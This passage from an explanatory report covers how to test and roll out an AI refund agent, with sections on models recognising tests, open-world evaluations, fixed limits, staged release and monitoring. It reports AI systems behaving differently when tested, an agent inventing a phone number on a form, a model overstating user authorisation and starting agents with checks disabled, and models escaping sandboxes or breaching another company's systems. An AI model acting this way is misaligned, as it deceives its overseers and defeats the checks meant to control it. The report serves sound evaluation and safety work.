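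The model may also have seen the test tasks, or close paraphrases of them, in training. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) add in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that any task specified precisely enough for a benchmark can also be trained on. The International Network suggests keeping questions or answers private. The shop should therefore write its own tasks rather than reuse public ones from τ-bench.

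### Models that recognise a test

The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that this 2025 model showed this awareness about 13% of the time, by calling the testers out or refusing to answer.

A model's output has since become a poor guide to whether it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute on two successive Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified test settings 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 identified them 45.5% of the time, but the rate of unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary, Anthropic's analysis of a later model's internal activations found signs that it suspected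 a test in about 29% of transcripts.

How often models voice awareness of being tested varies widely between models and tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six open-weight models voiced no awareness in at least 93.9% of their answers on an honesty test. The Claude 5.2 models released in November 2026 voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

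Testers cannot yet reliably detect recognition that a model keeps to itself. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add the symbol § to its answer when it believed it was being tested, without discussing the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activations, using three families of methods, and none did so reliably. Voiced suspicion does not separate tests from real use either. Before this training, the model suspected an evaluator's intent in 9.5% of a set of real user conversations, but in only 0.5% of the tasks in AgentHarm, a safety benchmark for agents. (Some of those users may have been testing the chatbot themselves.)

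It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signs of this recognition in Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, but Transformer reports that the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study of open-weight models in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested had at most small effects on the answers. Recognition can also make a model behave worse. In transcripts that monitoring had flagged, Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5.1 appeared to think the environment was fake and took an unauthorised action anyway.

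Suppose the refund agent recognised 45.5% of its test conversations as tests and never broke the policy in those. A true violation rate of 1% would then appear as 0.55%. Running more test conversations would not correct this, because the agent would recognise the same share of them. The shop can make its simulated customers more realistic by copying typing errors and abandoned requests from real chats. The best check, though, is to compare the results with conversations from real customers.

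### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues propose open-world evaluations as a way to observe agents outside benchmarks. An agent attempts one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting. People may step in when it meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, and researchers read the logs closely instead of relying on a score.

In their first such test, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 had to develop a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times, but only once because of the agent's own error, when it lost track of its credentials. The test cost about $1,000, nearly all of it spent on checking whether Apple had finished its review.

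The agent made up a phone number for Apple's form. Apple approved the app anyway, so a grader that checked only for publication would have recorded a success. The researchers found the made-up number only in the logs. They suggest their instructions may have encouraged the agent to invent it, because they had told the agent they would count avoidable requests for help.

The researchers also told the agent that it was being evaluated. They argue that hiding this from capable models is increasingly impractical, and that an agent that publishes the app has shown it can do so, whether or not it knew about the evaluation. The second argument does not apply to policy violations, because an agent that obeys a policy when it knows people are watching might not obey it otherwise.

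An open-world evaluation can't establish a violation rate. A single run without a violation gives an upper bound of 95% on the rate. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests are hard to reproduce, can't be used to rank agents and provide little evidence of typical reliability. The tests are useful for discovering kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for. The shop could have a few employees buy and return goods through the live site for a week, then read every log.

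### Limits and judgement

The reason to fix the limit in advance is that people who have spent months on an agent will be tempted to find its results good enough. El Filali and Bedar warn that without a traceable record of tests and thresholds, accountability turns into informal judgement and justification after the fact.

However, a numerical threshold chosen early may be wrong by the time it is applied. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting its main safety document, much of which dated from 2023, as its models approached or crossed thresholds in it. A single number also leaves out most of what the developer knows. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) favours safety cases, structured arguments about risk that combine many kinds of evidence. OpenAI describes them as a goal it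 is still working towards.

However, a safety case can include a fixed limit, and judgement without one has its own problems. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic does not say which biology results would have crossed its next threshold. Anthropic does set a number for another threshold, a doubling of the pace of its AI research. Mowshowitz cites an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, for a somewhat stronger internal model. Anthropic judged that the released model had not reached the threshold, but the day after the release the company acknowledged that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models.

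Suppose the limit is 2 and the test gives an interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The agent fails if the developer must show that the true value is below 2, but passes if someone else must show that it is above 2. A limit is therefore incomplete until the tester decides who bears the burden of proof. There appears to be no direct comparison of fixed limits and case-by-case judgement for agents, so the choice between them rests mostly on argument. A sensible compromise is to use judgement to delay a release that passed the test, but never to approve one that failed. The deploying organisation can still change the limit, but only before the next test.

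### Release in stages

A shop that deploys an agent on test results alone moves from simulated customers to all its real ones in one step. In a staged release, the agent first handles a small share of real conversations under monitoring, and the shop expands its role if the results remain good. These conversations also supply the sample that the test lacked. If the true violation rate turned out to be 3%, an agent handling all 10,000 of the shop's daily conversations would commit about 300 violations on the first day, compared with about 30 if it handled a tenth of them.

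Monitoring of real work also finds events too rare for most tests to catch. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, and very rarely starting other agents with the checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions. At that rate, a random sample of 4,000 completions would have at least a two-in-three chance of containing none. The true rate could be higher, because the figure counts only the cases that monitoring caught.

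OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a staged procedure for releasing models. In the research stage, models run in isolated computing environments (sandboxes), with no live internet access during frontier training. Employees then use the model for practical work, and the company monitors all internal uses that involve tools. The model becomes available outside the company only after this internal use. Moving to the next stage requires a safety review of whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. The Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it.

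The first stage can itself be unsafe. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then strengthened its procedure. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested its models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The models could solve most of these scenarios only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. The shop's test copy should therefore have no working connection to its payment system.

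### Irreversible harm and autonomy

Staged release limits how many people an error affects, but it cannot undo the first error. Suppose the agent gives a customer's address to a stranger in 0.1% of conversations, and the shop takes three days to notice. The expected number of disclosures is 0.3 at 100 conversations a day and 30 at 10,000 a day. This reduction is very valuable for a privacy breach, but staged release is not enough if a single error could ruin the shop or endanger someone. In that case, the shop has to prevent the action altogether.

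Often the shop can make an action reversible instead. It can hold refunds for 24 hours before the money leaves, or mark records as deleted and erase them a month later. It can't take back an address once the agent has disclosed it, so the tool that looks up addresses should return nothing until the identity check has succeeded. Monitors also have to search for addresses given to the wrong person, because the customer may never find out and complain.

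More autonomous agents should require more evidence because fewer people are there to catch their mistakes. Suppose the shop will accept wrongful payments in 1% of conversations, and an employee who approves each refund catches four out of five wrongful ones. The agent can then have a violation rate of up to 5%, and 59 tasks without a violation are enough to support that limit. Without the employee, the agent has to meet the 1% limit alone, which takes 299 tasks without a violation. The shop should measure the employees' catch rate with planted cases, as it does for annotators.

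Longer periods without supervision also make it more likely that an error takes effect before anyone catches it. If 1% of an agent's refunds are wrong and someone checks only after every 20, there is an 18% chance that at least one wrong payment has gone out before the check.

### A plan for the refund agent

Suppose the agent saves the shop $1.50 per conversation, and an average violation costs $100 in lost money, staff time and lost business. The agent stops paying for itself at a violation rate of 1.5%. At 10,000 conversations a day, releasing an agent with a rate of 3% would lose $15,000 a day, and holding back one with a rate of 0.3% would forgo a net saving of $12,000 a day. Both errors are expensive, so a test that no agent could pass would also be a mistake. The shop sets its limit on the violation rate at 1%, below the break-even rate, to leave some room for violations that its readers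 miss.

Payments above $100 and disclosures of personal data count as severe violations. The software blocks both, and a single one in a test or in use sends the agent back to development. The agent must also handle at least 80% of legitimate requests correctly, so that it can't pass by refusing everything.

Before the test, the shop fixes the agent's dated model name, prompts, tools, memory and retry rules. It tests only this agent because it makes no claim about any other.

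The team first runs a pilot of 100 simulated conversations, which two people label, and uses it to clarify the rules and tune the agent and the judge. The acceptance test then uses 915 new tasks, run once each, and the agent passes if it commits at most four violations. To measure consistency, the agent repeats 50 of these tasks four more times. A program checks the repeats for task success, and they don't count towards the four-violation limit.

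One person labels all 915 conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. A second person labels those the judge flagged and a random tenth of the rest, and the two settle any disagreement from the evidence. The shop also mixes in 50 recordings with planted violations. If the readers catch 45 of them, their true catch rate could be as low as 80%, so the upper bound of 1% rises to 1.25%, which is still below the rate at which the agent loses money. If they catch fewer than 45, the shop improves the review process before accepting the result.

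With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the judge will flag about 5.3% of conversations if the true violation rate is 0.3%. Even after correcting for the judge's errors, the estimated rate is too uncertain to check a 1% limit, so the shop checks the limit with human labels and uses the judge to raise alarms. At full traffic, the alarm goes off when the judge flags more than 6% of a day's conversations. If the true rate rose to 1.5%, the chance of an alarm on the first day would be 87%, and false alarms would be very rare if it stayed at 0.3%.

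After the test, the agent drafts refunds for 915 real customers, and staff approve or correct each one before any money moves. As in the test, the agent passes if it commits at most four violations, but these customers are real, so it can't recognise them as simulated. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.3% passes both rounds about three times in four.

Next, the agent pays refunds on its own in a tenth of the traffic for three days, or 3,000 conversations. People read every flagged conversation and a random sample of 305. If they find four or more violations in the sample, the agent returns to the approval stage. This would happen about 98% of the time if the true violation rate were 3%, and less than 2% of the time if it were 0.3%. The stage lasts only three days because each day costs about $10,800 in forgone savings if the agent is good. Fraudsters may need longer than that to find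 a weakness, so after full release people continue to read a random 305 conversations a month, which gives a sample of 915 every quarter.

If the agent commits 15 or more violations in the 915 test tasks, the evidence shows that it exceeds the limit, and it goes back to development. Between five and 14 violations is inconclusive. The agent may then draft refunds for staff to approve, but it may not pay them on its own. Drafting is acceptable because even 14 violations put the upper bound on the violation rate at 2.4%, and staff who catch four in five violations would reduce that to less than 0.5%. The shop can fix the cause and test the new version on new tasks, but it may not retest the same version in the hope of a luckier result.

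**Retesting.** A new model or scaffold needs the full acceptance test and then the stages again. The shop also investigates, and puts staff back in charge of approvals in the meantime, when:

- the daily alarm goes off, or the agent starts failing the small set of tasks it runs every day;
- the refund policy changes;
- the mix of requests shifts, for example if the share of orders with two gift cards doubles;
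- staff discover a new kind of fraud.

The table gives the totals up to full release. The planted recordings are not runs of the agent, so they add labels only.

| Step | Runs | First readings | Second readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Acceptance test | 915 | 915 | 135 |
| Planted violations | 0 | 50 | 45 |
| Repeats of 50 tasks | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval stage | 915 | 915 | 135 |
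| Limited release | 3,000 | 450 | 0 |
| Total | 5,130 | 2,430 | 415 |

Of the 5,130 runs, 1,215 use simulated customers and 3,915 are conversations with real ones. The 2,845 human labels take about 475 hours at ten minutes each. At $40 an hour, they cost about $19,000, which a good agent would earn back in less than two days of full use.
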